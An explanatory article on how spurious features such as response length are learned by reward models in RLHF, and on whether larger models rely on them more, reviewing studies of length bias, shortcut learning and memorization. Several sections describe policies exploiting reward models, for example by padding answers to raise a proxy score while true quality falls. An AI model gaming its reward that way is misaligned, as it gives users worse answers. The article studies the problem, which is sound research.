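# Does model size make reliance on spurious features in reward data better or worse?

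## How reward data can teach the wrong feature

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It suits goals that nobody can write down as a rule, such as being helpful, because a person who can't define a helpful answer can usually say which of two answers helped more. Developers collect many such judgements, train a second model to predict them, and use its predictions to train the first. RLHF is one stage of "post-training", the work developers do on a language model after its initial training on text. Other stages include imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

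Reward data records which answer people chose but not why, so the reward model can learn a property that merely tends to accompany good answers, such as length, formatting or agreement with the user. A larger model might be better at distinguishing quality from these properties, or it might find more of them and rely on them more. Both are plausible, and much of the apparent disagreement between experiments comes from different definitions of "larger" and "rely on".

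### From comparisons to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a basic pipeline with three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They then show people a prompt with two responses and ask which is better. The two responses and the label recording that choice make a preference pair. Developers use these pairs to train a reward model, which scores a response to a given prompt. In the last step, a policy, the model that writes responses, answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable.

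A reward model is usually a language model with a small addition: one linear layer that turns the network's internal state at the end of the response into a single number. The labels are comparisons, though, and contain no numbers to imitate. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, closes the gap. It gives every item a hidden positive strength and sets the chance that A beats B at A's strength divided by the sum of the two. If each strength is e raised to the power of a score r, this becomes

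p(A preferred) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Only the difference counts, so adding ten to every score changes nothing, and a score of 4 has no meaning by itself. Training minimizes the average, over all pairs, of

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are tied, 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2. The formula uses only the scores, with no term for helpfulness or truth. Rewarding any property that favors the chosen response in most pairs will therefore lower the loss, whatever the annotators had in mind.

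Some reward models, known as judges, generate their verdict as text, with or without written reasoning before it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to train a policy without a separate reward model. Its method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the policy on the preference pairs with the same kind of loss. It scores a response by how much more probable it is under the policy than under the starting model. The policy is then its own implicit reward model, so a misleading pattern in the pairs affects it directly.

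### Length as the example

An intended feature is the property that the people collecting the labels want to reward, such as correctness or helpfulness. A spurious feature predicts the labels without being that property. In the standard example from image recognition, photographs of waterbirds mostly have water in the background. A classifier can therefore separate waterbirds from landbirds fairly well by looking at the background, but it fails on a landbird beside a lake. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, notes that which feature is spurious depends on the task. If the task were to sort the same photographs by habitat, the background would be relevant and the bird would be the spurious feature.

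Length is the best-studied case in reward data. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, used a public set of preference pairs from the AI company Anthropic. The preferred response was the longer one in about 58% of their test pairs, so a rule that always picks the longer response would be right about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, tried the same rule on three other datasets. The rule scored 55.7% on answers to general questions compared by people, 59.6% on technical answers ranked by upvotes, and 63.1% on conversations labeled by an automatic procedure.

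Even these small edges can make up a large part of what a reward model learns. On the first of those datasets, the fully trained reward model reached only 61.5%, about six points more than counting words did.

Length is less clearly a spurious feature than the one in the bird example. A longer answer can contain more information, as Singhal and colleagues accept, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) treats part of the link between length and reward as a sign of real informativeness. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate length from quality, with practising lawyers as judges. They had a language model write responses to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, and the better response was longer in 99.3% of the comparisons. In a follow-up, they took 300 of these comparisons and replaced each weaker response with a new one, written to be longer than the best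 response by about as many words as the old one had been shorter. When the same lawyers judged the new pairs, their preference for the best response fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

Yang and colleagues use a simple model to split the result into two parts. Let Q be the advantage that the best response keeps whatever its length, and L the part that changes sign when the lengths are reversed. Then the first figure is 50 + Q + L and the second is 50 + Q − L, which gives L = 13.3 percentage points and Q = 7.0. About two thirds of the original advantage was therefore associated with length. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of 6% to 57% for the share not associated with length. The researchers do not call all of L a bias, because a longer draft may contain more useful analysis and rewriting may change the quality in other ways. A reward model that ignored length entirely would probably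 miss some of what these lawyers valued. Length becomes a problem for training, and spurious in the relevant sense, when it outweighs quality.

### Why ordinary accuracy misses it

Developers normally check a reward model on held-out pairs, which come from the same collection as the training pairs but are not used in training. This check is weak at detecting reliance on length. The held-out pairs have the same 58 to 42 split, so the length rule is right as often as it was in training. When the longer response is also the better one, a model that scores quality and a model that scores length choose the same response. Only pairs in which the shorter response is better can distinguish the two models, because the one that scores length gets all of those pairs wrong.

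Zhao and colleagues scored their reward models separately on the two kinds of pair. The table compares a standard reward model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and a version of it they trained to give less weight to length.

| Scorer | All pairs | Longer response preferred | Shorter response preferred | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length rule | 58% | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
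| Standard reward model | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% | 23.8 points |
| Length-corrected reward model | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% | 7.9 points |

The standard model has slightly higher overall accuracy, but it is only seven points above chance on the pairs where length misleads. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) defines length bias as the difference in the last column, which is accuracy when the preferred answer is longer minus accuracy when it is shorter. Another common measure is worst-group error, the error rate on the subgroup where a model performs worst. Here it is 43% for the standard model and 34% for the corrected one, though their average errors are nearly identical.

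The difference suggests that the reward model relies on length but doesn't prove it. Pairs in which the shorter response won might be harder for other reasons, such as closer quality between the responses or less careful labeling. Singhal and colleagues sorted training pairs by how confidently the reward model ranked them and found that most of its confident mistakes favored the longer response. Difficulty alone should make the model less confident, so these errors look much more like the result of a learned rule that longer is better.

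Learning the wrong feature matters more once a policy trains against the reward model's score. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) point out that a reward model can do almost perfectly on held-out pairs and still misdirect a policy, because the policy's responses drift away from the kind of text in the dataset. Newer reward models still respond to length, politeness and formatting, according to *SteerRM* (2026).

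### Detection, reliance and exploitation

Saying a model "learns" a spurious feature can mean several things. The survey of shortcuts distinguishes a correlation in the data from a shortcut, which appears only when a model bases its decisions on that correlation. For reward models, it helps to keep three terms separate.

- **Detection** is finding the feature: the network's internal state carries information about length, whether or not the score makes use of it.
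- **Reliance** is letting the feature decide when it conflicts with the intended one. Pairs with a better, shorter response test for it.
- **Exploitation** is raising the feature through optimization at the cost of quality, and it requires a policy as well as a reward model.

A larger reward model can detect more spurious features and still rely less on a particular one, as an invented example shows. Let q be the quality of a response in some agreed unit, l its length in hundreds of words, and f the amount of flattery in it. A small reward model cannot detect flattery and scores responses as q + l. A larger one scores them as 3q + l + 0.2f, so it rewards an additional spurious feature but gives length less weight relative to quality. Suppose one response is better than another by one unit but 100 words shorter, and neither contains flattery. The small model scores them equally, which gives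 the better response a 50% chance of being preferred. The larger model scores the better response 2 points higher, which raises that chance to 88%.

Exploitation depends on what the policy can do. Suppose that it can add 200 words of padding for every unit of quality it gives up. The small reward model pays +1 for that trade and the larger one −1, so training against the larger model discourages it. But a more capable policy may find a way to add 400 words for the same loss of quality, and then both reward models pay, +3 and +1. A reward model that does well on conflicting pairs can still be open to a policy that pushes the feature far enough. (Real scores are not straight lines. In the models that Zhao and colleagues studied, reward climbed steadily with length up to about 100 tokens, or word pieces, and then flattened, which limits what padding can earn.)

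Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, saw the same gap in experiments. When they optimized a reward that relied on the wrong features, the policy moved away from the data used to learn that reward and ended with a high learned reward but a low true reward.

Seeing this happen requires two scores: the proxy reward, an imperfect score that the policy is trained to raise, and the gold reward, which stands for true quality in the experiment. Human judgements would be the natural gold reward, but they cost too much to collect at every stage of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This gold model labelled pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels.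 They could then track both scores during optimization and find the point after which raising the proxy reward lowers the gold reward, which is called overoptimization. However, if the gold model itself gives higher scores to long answers, the experiment treats length as part of true quality, and comparing the two scores can't reveal the mistake.

### What "scale" can refer to

At least five quantities go by the name of scale in this literature.

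Reward-model size is the number of parameters in the model that scores responses, and policy size is the number in the model that writes them. Increasing the two can have opposite effects on reliance on spurious features. In the padding example, a larger reward model eliminated one trade, but a more capable policy found another.

Adding labelled preference pairs from the same source increases the amount of data without changing its composition. The data then includes more examples in which the shorter response is better, but the length rule still holds in 58% of pairs.

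Pretraining, the initial training on text before any preference pairs, affects which features a model can already recognize when reward training starts. It can also confound comparisons of model size, because two public models of different sizes may differ in the amount and quality of their pretraining text. Comparing them would then measure the combined effect of size and pretraining.

The last is the amount of optimization, meaning how hard training pushes the policy towards a high score. The usual measure is Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained policy has moved from its starting point. It is the average, over responses the trained policy writes, of the logarithm of the response's current probability divided by its probability at the start. It is zero for an unchanged policy. Many developers subtract a multiple of it from the reward during training, which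 keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

Best-of-n sampling optimizes against the reward model without changing the policy's parameters. It generates n responses from the policy and selects the one the reward model scores highest. The KL divergence depends only on n and equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.2 for eight responses and 5.9 for a thousand. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare methods, since reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar gain. A policy can also change substantially without affecting either reward.

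Gao and colleagues could vary these quantities one at a time. In one set of runs, they fixed the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the data at 90,000 comparisons, and changed only the size of the proxy reward model, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Few other experiments separate the quantities this cleanly. With DPO, policy size and reward model size can't be varied separately, because the policy and the implicit reward model are the same network.

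## Why a network prefers an easy feature to the intended one

A reward model learns about length and quality at the same time, from the same pairs of responses, and learning one slows learning the other. The Bradley-Terry loss scales each pair's gradient by 1 − sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). This factor is 0.50 when the two rewards are equal, 0.12 when the chosen response's reward is higher by 2, and 0.88 when it is lower by 2. If the model already ranks a pair correctly and confidently because of length, it therefore learns little about quality from that pair.

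*Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates the effect with a small network and points on a plane. In one arrangement, no straight line separates the two classes, and the network uses both coordinates. After a slight shift of the points, a straight line can separate the classes, and the network learns to use only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different optimizer and several kinds of regularization (techniques that discourage overfitting) did not change this.

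How much starvation to expect depends on how often the easy feature is right. Suppose a reward model uses only length and adds w to the score of the longer response. Training raises w until the gradient from pairs in which the longer response won balances the gradient from the other pairs. If the longer response wins in a share p of pairs, this happens at w = log(p / (1 − p)). When p is 58%, w is 0.32, and each pair in which the longer response won still contributes a gradient of 0.42, compared with 0.50 at the start of training. If p were 95%, w would reach 2.94 and that gradient would drop to 0.05. Starvation should therefore be mild for length in ordinary reward data and severe for a feature that is almost always right.

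In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) found a threshold of this kind. Their inputs were strings of +1s and −1s. In one version, the label was the product of ten particular entries, and the spurious feature was the product of four others, a much easier feature for a network to find. The simpler the spurious feature, the longer the network generally took to learn the intended one. Training time changed little as the correlation between the two features grew stronger, until the correlation reached a certain point and training time rose sharply. With unlimited fresh examples, the network still learned the intended feature completely, even when the two features agreed 99% of the time. With a limited dataset, the delay made the network perform worse.

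They also found that separate groups of neurons learned the two features, and that the group for the spurious feature remained after the network had mastered the intended one. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data reduced the weight on that group, so the network still detected the spurious feature but relied on it less.

### Predictivity and availability

A feature's predictivity is the share of training examples that a rule using only that feature would label correctly. In the Anthropic preference data, length has a predictivity of 58%. A feature's availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "availability" to explain why networks use some features more than their predictivity would justify.

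The researchers built datasets in which they could set how predictive a feature was separately from how available it was. Each example started from two hidden numbers, one for the core (intended) feature and one for the shortcut. The sign of the core number matched the label 90% of the time, and the sign of the shortcut number matched it no more often than that. They turned each number into a pattern spread over 100 input values and added the two patterns together. Multiplying the shortcut's pattern by a large factor made the shortcut more available without making it more predictive.

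After training a network on 3,200 such examples, they tested it on a grid of 900 combinations, including many in which the two features predicted different labels. Because the features were correlated, even an ideal classifier would use the shortcut somewhat. Their measure, shortcut bias, is therefore the network's reliance on the shortcut minus the ideal classifier's, on a scale from −1 to 1.

When the two features were equally predictive, networks preferred the more available one. When the shortcut was sufficiently more available, they preferred it even though it was less predictive. The researchers then fixed the shortcut at 85% predictivity and 64 times the amplification of the core feature, and varied the network's depth (the number of layers) and width. The trend they report is that bias grew with depth, so this is evidence about deeper networks and only indirectly about larger ones.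 Linear networks showed little bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

Their theory, which covers very wide two-layer networks, gives the same contrast. A linear network has no bias toward available features. A network with ReLU units, which pass positive inputs through and set negative ones to zero, is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product a × μ, where a is the feature's amplification and μ is a measure of signal strength that rises with predictivity. A predictivity of 58% corresponds to a μ of 0.20, 70% to 0.52, and 90% to 1.28. So length at 58% would dominate quality at 70% only if it were more than 2.6 times as available, and quality at 90% only if it were more than 6.3 times as available. The proof uses several approximations and very simple data, so these factors show how availability and predictivity trade off but aren't estimates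 for a real reward model.

The same thing happens with photographs. Hermann and colleagues trained a standard image network to tell waterbirds from landbirds, using images in which the bird was 99% predictive of the label. As they made the background more predictive, accuracy on images with a conflicting background fell much further than it would for an ideal classifier. Enlarging the bird, cutting patches out of the background or removing the background's color restored some of the accuracy. These changes make the background harder to use without changing how well it predicts the label, which is good evidence that the network relied on the background because of its availability.

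*What shapes feature representations?* (2020) found that networks tend to favor the feature that is easiest to decode before any training, which helps in guessing in advance which features will be available. Length is probably among the easiest for a reward model, because the model computes its score at the last token of the response and has information about that token's position. Correctness may be harder to decode because it can require following an argument through several steps.

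*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured availability in trained models and found that it rose with the shortcut's correlation with the true label, so availability and correlation are harder to separate in practice than in a synthetic dataset. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), classifiers relied about equally on an easy and a hard feature when both were weak predictors, and increasingly favored the easy one as both became stronger predictors. Preference labels are noisy and length predicts them only weakly, so length may be less dangerous than the image experiments suggest.

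### How much weight length should get

An ideal predictor of the labels would rely partly on length. Suppose a reward model's estimate of quality predicts the label in 70% of pairs and length alone predicts it in 58%. Suppose also that the two cues are independent given the label, meaning that for any given label, an error in one doesn't change the chance of an error in the other. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) describes the best way to combine such cues, which Nitzan and Paroush proved in 1982. The predictor gives each cue a weight equal to its log-odds of being right, log(p / (1 − p)), then adds the weights of the cues that favor one response and subtracts the weights of those that favor the other.

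The model gives quality a weight of 0.85 and length a weight of 0.32. When both favor the same response, the weights add up to 1.17, which means a 76% chance that people preferred that response. When they conflict, the difference is 0.52 in favor of the higher-quality response, which means a 63% chance that people preferred it. The second column shows a better model, which identifies the higher-quality response in 90% of pairs.

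| | Quality read at 70% | Quality read at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on quality | 0.85 | 2.20 |
| Weight on length | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Length weight relative to quality weight | 38% | 15% |
| Confidence when the cues agree | 76% | 93% |
| Confidence when they conflict | 63% | 87% |
| Average loss using quality only | 0.611 | 0.325 |
| Average loss using both cues | 0.600 | 0.320 |

Length has less relative influence in the better model, but its weight is the same. It also never changes the verdict in this example. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) shows that with only two cues, the log-odds rule is exactly as accurate as the better cue alone. Length does improve the confidence attached to the verdict, which lowers the loss slightly, so training will keep the length cue. In real data, the evidence about quality varies from pair to pair, and length determines the verdict where that evidence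 is worth less than 0.32. A policy trained on either model's score also gets the extra 0.32 for a longer answer.

In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) analyzed how this weight arises in DPO when the implicit reward is a weighted sum of features. The first training step moves the weight on a spurious feature in proportion to the feature's average difference between chosen and rejected responses. (If a pair counts as +1 when the chosen response is longer and −1 when it is shorter, that average is 0.58 − 0.42 = 0.16.) The weight is generally still nonzero at the optimum, even with unlimited data from the same source. A spurious feature that is correlated with the intended one can also gain weight when its own average difference is zero.

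The exception is when the labels depend only on the intended features and the model reads those features perfectly. The two contributions then cancel, because length adds no information about the label beyond what quality provides. If longer responses win only because they tend to be better, a model that reads quality well enough can bring the weight on length close to zero, but no improvement in reading quality will remove that weight if annotators also choose longer responses for their length. The worked example keeps the full 0.32 because it assumes that length carries information about the label that the quality reading lacks.

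### Regularization, simplicity and overparameterization

In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) examine why a model uses the spurious feature even in the favorable case where the labels depend only on the core feature plus random noise. Their running example is a picture of a boat on a blue background. They measure reliance by replacing the boat with an unrelated object, such as a truck, and keeping the background. The amount of spurious correlation, C, is the covariance between the model's output on the altered picture and the original label. If the model ignores backgrounds, C is zero.

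For ordinary linear regression with more examples than parameters, C is zero on average. Adding ridge regularization, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, makes C positive. For example, if two features are exact copies, putting a weight of 1 on the first gives a sum of squared weights of 1, while putting 0.5 on each gives the same predictions with a sum of only 0.5. The penalty therefore spreads weight from the core feature to anything correlated with it. As the penalty gets stronger, C rises at first but eventually falls, because a very strong penalty shrinks all of the model's outputs toward zero.

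C also tends to be larger when the spurious feature is more strongly correlated with the core feature, and when it is simpler, meaning that most of its variation lies along a few directions. A background whose pixels all change together is simple in this sense. When Bombari and Mondelli processed the backgrounds of real boat and truck images to spread their variation out, C fell.

Some regularization improves predictions, so removing it is not an attractive remedy. Given enough data, the penalty with the lowest test loss provably lies in the range where C is positive and still rising. This is partly because test images from the same source also tend to show boats on blue backgrounds, so the background helps whenever the evidence about the boat is imperfect. The benefit disappears if objects and backgrounds are paired at random. Similarly, a developer who tunes a reward model on held-out pairs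 from the training collection could select for some reliance on length.

Overparameterized models, those large enough to fit every training example, behave as though they had a penalty even if nobody adds one. Bombari and Mondelli prove this for random-features models, which pass the input through a large fixed layer of random nonlinear units and train only the weights on top. With many more units than examples, such a model makes nearly the same predictions as linear regression with a ridge penalty of

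(2d / n) × (nonlinearity) + (2d / (μ₁² p)) × λ.

Here n is the number of examples, d the dimension of each of the two features, p the number of trainable weights and λ any penalty added on purpose. "Nonlinearity" compares the curved part of the units' response with its straight part, whose size is μ₁. When λ is zero, only the first term remains, and it is positive for any nonlinear unit. In the paper's simulations, C was clearly above zero for a common curved unit and close to zero for an almost straight one.

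The theorem explains why an overparameterized model keeps some reliance on spurious features that plain regression would avoid. It does not prove that bigger models rely on them more, because once a model is in that regime, adding parameters leaves the first term unchanged (it does not contain p) and shrinks the second. Random-features models also can't learn new features, which is much of what people hope to gain from a larger network.

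### Two predictions for larger models

One prediction is that larger models rely less on spurious features because they extract the intended one better, which is the move from the first column of the table to the second. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) gives a criterion for when the intended feature becomes worth learning. It treats a learner as choosing the rule that minimizes the total number of bits needed to describe the rule and to encode the labels with its help. On small datasets, the learner chooses a simple shortcut. As the dataset grows, it switches to a more complex rule once that rule's better predictions save more bits than its longer description adds.

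With the numbers above, judging quality with 70% accuracy saves 0.10 bits per pair compared with using length alone. If the quality rule takes 5,000 more bits to describe (an invented figure), the savings make up for them after about 50,000 pairs. At 90% accuracy, the rule saves 0.51 bits per pair, so fewer than 10,000 pairs are enough. A model that learned a good notion of correctness in pretraining needs fewer bits to describe the rule, because description length depends on what the learner already knows. More data of the same kind can lead a model to start using quality while it still uses length, which is consistent with the result of Moya and colleagues.

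The opposite prediction is that larger models rely more on spurious features because size strengthens the preference for easy ones. Hermann and colleagues' result on depth suggests this, as does *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), a study of models that forecast numerical sequences. Given a simple and a complex continuation of the same sequence, larger models preferred the simple one more strongly than smaller models did. However, forecasting numbers is very different from scoring text, and the study describes the preference as an advantage because it helps the models generalize.

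A preference for easy features does harm only when the spurious feature is the easier one. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) shows this with images of digits that have a spurious pixel added, comparing standard gradient descent, which concentrates on the dominant feature, with Muon, an optimizer that learns features more evenly. Gradient descent did better when the pixel was faint, because the digit was dominant, and Muon did better when the pixel was bright. A stronger preference for easy features could therefore help a larger reward model if it finds correctness easy to recognize, but would push it toward rewarding length when errors are so subtle that it can barely detect them.

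Both predictions also assume that the pairs in which length is misleading keep pushing the model away from relying on length throughout training. But a model large enough to memorize those pairs can fit them without learning to judge quality, which weakens their effect on the rest of training.

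## How extra capacity lets a model memorize the exceptions

A model memorizes a training example when it fits that example using details that don't help it fit any others. A reward model could learn that the response mentioning a certain bakery in Porto beat a longer one, without learning why it was better. If the model memorizes the pairs in which the shorter response won, it can keep the rule that longer is better and still make no errors on its training data.

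*An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) makes the main case that larger models do worse for this reason. The paper uses two sets of photographs. In CelebA, a collection of celebrities' faces, the task is to recognize blond hair, and gender is the spurious feature because few of the blond people are men. Waterbirds is the bird-and-background problem described earlier. Each set has four groups, one for every combination of label and spurious feature. Blond men make up less than 1% of the CelebA training images, and waterbirds on land about 1% of the Waterbirds images.

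Groups that small have almost no influence on an ordinary average loss. The researchers therefore upweighted them, dividing each image's loss by its group's share of the data so that all four groups counted equally. To vary model size, they widened an image network for CelebA. For Waterbirds, they passed the output of a fixed, pretrained image network through a layer of 1 to 10,000 random units and trained only the weights applied to that layer's output.

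The narrowest CelebA network misclassified 25.6% of the test images in its worst group. As network width increased, training error fell to zero and average test error improved, but worst-group error rose above 60%. On Waterbirds, a model with 90 random units had a worst-group error of 26.6%, and no model large enough to fit every training image did better than 42.4%. The large models had their highest test error on the smallest groups, blond men and waterbirds on land, even though they classified every training image in those groups correctly.

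There is also some evidence of memorization inside a network. In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025), You, Dai and colleagues trained a standard image network on Waterbirds without upweighting. Accuracy was 12 to 13 points lower on test images than on training images for the two groups with a misleading background, but less than 2 points lower for the other two. Setting up to three of the network's channels to zero changed training accuracy by as much as 12 points on the misleading groups and by about 2 points on the others. Test accuracy on the misleading groups stayed fairly stable, which suggests that those channels stored information about particular training images. The network also failed to fit many of the exceptions at all, classifying only 48% of its training images of landbirds over water correctly.

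### Counting the exceptions

Sagawa and colleagues studied why a large model would memorize the exceptions to a spurious rule when it could learn the intended one. They used synthetic data so that they could control how informative each feature was. Each example has a label and a spurious attribute, both either +1 or −1. The model's input is 100 noisy readings of the label, with a variance of 100, and 100 much cleaner readings of the attribute, with a variance of 1. The attribute matches the label in 90% of the 3,000 training examples.

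A model that must fit every training example has fewer to memorize if it uses the spurious rule than if it uses the core rule. Averaging 100 readings divides the variance by 100, so the averaged spurious reading has a variance of 0.01 and identifies the attribute almost perfectly. A rule that uses it is wrong only when the attribute and the label differ, which happens in 300 examples. The averaged core reading has a variance of 1. It has the wrong sign when noise pushes it more than one standard deviation in the wrong direction, which happens in 15.9% of examples, or about 476.

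| Share of examples where attribute and label match | Exceptions to the spurious rule | Exceptions to the core rule | Rule with fewer exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 300 | 476 | Spurious |
| 84% | 480 | 476 | About equal |
| 50% | 1,500 | 476 | Core |

The simulations match the count for both a 90% and a 50% majority. With a 90% majority, a model too small to fit all the data had the lowest worst-group error, 28.5%, while the error of the largest models leveled off at around 55%. With a 50% majority, large models had a lower worst-group error than every small one. Large models also did best when the researchers kept the 90% majority but replaced the spurious readings with pure noise.

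The count is only an illustration, because it compares two pure rules and gives every exception equal weight, whereas a real model can use both features. A model that weights the two features by their log-odds, as in the earlier example with length and quality, leaves only about 210 exceptions. It is wrong on about 2% of the majority examples and 54% of the minority ones. The 54% is close to the 55% in the simulations, but the match may be partly luck, because training doesn't directly minimize the number of exceptions.

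The paper's own argument is about the size of the weights, in a simpler setting where each example has one core feature, one spurious feature and many random noise values. When there are many more noise values per example than there are examples, any two examples' noise vectors are nearly perpendicular. The model can then memorize an example by adding weight along its noise vector, which corrects the output on that example and barely changes the output on the others. Each memorized example adds to the sum of the squared weights.

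Logistic regression without regularization, trained for long enough on data it can fit, approaches the solution that separates the classes by a fixed margin with the smallest sum of squared weights. Sagawa and colleagues bound this sum for models that use only one of the two features:

- spurious feature only: ‖w‖² ≤ γ₁² + γ₂ × n_min / σ²
- core feature only: ‖w‖² ≥ γ₃ × n / σ²

Here n is the number of training examples, n_min is the number of minority examples (the exceptions), σ² measures the size of the noise vectors, and the γs are constants. The weights needed to fit the data using the spurious feature grow with the number of exceptions, while those needed using the core feature grow with the size of the whole dataset, because the core feature is noisy and fails on a constant fraction of examples. When exceptions are rare enough, the spurious solution has smaller weights, and training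 finds it.

The full theorem also covers models that mix the features. Under its assumptions, a sufficiently overparameterized model has a worst-group error of at least two thirds, while a model trained with upweighting but without the noise values can keep that error below a quarter. The theorem requires an almost noiseless spurious feature and a majority of at least 99.95%, so it proves that the effect can happen without showing that it is common.

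Length in preference data is a much weaker cue. In 100,000 pairs, a length rule that is right 58% of the time leaves 42,000 exceptions to memorize, while a quality rule that is right 70% of the time leaves 30,000. A reward model therefore wouldn't reduce memorization by relying on length instead of quality. It could on prompts where it judges quality correctly less than 58% of the time, perhaps because the errors are subtle. It could also reduce memorization by relying on other spurious features that are right far more often than length.

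### Why discarding data worked better than upweighting

Upweighting works on a small model because the model can't fit every example. Giving errors on blond men more weight forces it to give up some accuracy elsewhere, and relying on gender then raises the weighted loss more than it lowers it. A large model can memorize the blond men instead, and upweighting them then has little effect. If it classifies a memorized picture of a blond man correctly with a score of 10, the loss on that picture is about 0.00005, and even a weight of 117, roughly what a blond man received in CelebA, raises it only to 0.005. In logistic regression on data that the model can separate, training approaches the same classifier whatever positive weights the examples have.

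This explanation predicts that upweighting should work again if something prevents the model from fitting all of its training data. Sagawa and colleagues tested this by adding a strong penalty on large weights, and worst-group error in the large upweighted models fell substantially. With this penalty, larger models now seemed to do better on Waterbirds, but the best CelebA model was still one of the smaller ones.

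The researchers also tried subsampling, randomly discarding examples until every group was as small as the smallest. This left only 3.4% of the CelebA images and 4.6% of the Waterbirds images, but larger models now had lower worst-group error than smaller ones. A large CelebA network trained this way reached 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best upweighted network, and their average errors were about the same.

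In the synthetic example, subsampling would keep the 300 minority examples and only 300 of the 2,700 majority ones. The spurious rule would still have 300 exceptions, but the core rule would have only about 95 instead of 476, because most of its exceptions were in the discarded data. A model that memorizes whatever its rule gets wrong would then have far fewer examples to memorize with the core rule than with the spurious one.

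Subsampling lowers average accuracy. The same kind of large CelebA network had an average error of 4.6% when trained on all the images without upweighting, and 11.1% after subsampling. A developer who cares only about typical images would prefer the network trained on all the images, despite its poor performance on blond men.

### Size without upweighting

In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when developers don't know the groups and so can't upweight them. They varied the depth and width of several kinds of network and trained each to minimize the ordinary average loss. Their datasets included CelebA, Waterbirds and MultiNLI, a language task where the model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious feature in MultiNLI is a negation word such as "never", which is much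 more common in contradictions.

Larger models did no worse on the worst group in any of these settings. Size made little difference for networks trained from scratch. Larger pretrained networks improved on Waterbirds and MultiNLI and stayed about the same on CelebA. On Waterbirds, a pretrained network with 152 layers had a worst-group error about 18% lower than one with 18 layers.

The apparent conflict with Sagawa and colleagues comes from upweighting. When they trained models without it, size did no harm, and worst-group error was above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds for both small and large models. Upweighting lowered the error of small models to about 26%, but larger models lost that improvement.

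The larger models improved on a poor baseline, which affects how good their results look. With ordinary training, Pham and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 39.5% on Waterbirds. They compare this with 84.6% in earlier work using group DRO, a method that uses group labels to train on whichever group currently has the highest loss. They recommend group DRO when group labels are available.

Pretraining accounts for another part of the difference. In the Waterbirds experiment of Sagawa and colleagues, every model received the same features from the same pretrained network, so adding random units gave the model more room to memorize but no new information about birds. A larger pretrained network can also provide better features. In the synthetic example, a reading of the core feature that was right more than 90% of the time would leave fewer than 300 exceptions, and the core rule would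 then require less memorization than the spurious one at any model size.

A later study, *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024), complicates the reassuring result of Pham and colleagues. The researchers fine-tuned pretrained models with 3.4 million to 101 million parameters until most of them fitted all their training data. They tried several forms of class balancing, which gives each label equal influence but requires no knowledge of the groups. With a suitable method, larger models generally did better on the worst group, by up to 12 percentage points among models that fitted every training example and up to 40 points among models that didn't. With no balancing or the wrong method, larger models did no better and sometimes worse, most clearly on a set of online comments labeled as toxic or harmless.

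The method of balancing the classes mattered a great deal. When LaBonte and colleagues upweighted the rarer label or showed its examples more often, worst-group accuracy on CelebA and on the online comments rose early in training and then collapsed. They attribute the collapse to overfitting on the few minority examples, as the memorization account would predict. Discarding examples of the more common label avoided the collapse on those datasets but hurt results on Waterbirds, where it removed many of the already scarce pictures of landbirds over water. When they repeated Pham and colleagues' experiments with class balancing, increasing model size helped much more on Waterbirds than it had without balancing. On CelebA, balancing improved the results at every size but didn't change the trend.

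| Training | Models | Worst-group error as size increases |
|---|---|---|
| Small groups upweighted (Sagawa and colleagues) | Wider network, or more random units on fixed features | Rises |
| Majority groups subsampled (Sagawa and colleagues) | Same | Falls |
| Ordinary average loss (Pham and colleagues) | Trained from scratch | About flat |
| Ordinary average loss (Pham and colleagues) | Pretrained | Falls on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, flat on CelebA |
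| Suitable class balancing (LaBonte and colleagues) | Pretrained | Generally falls |
| No class balancing or an unsuitable method (LaBonte and colleagues) | Pretrained | Flat or rises |

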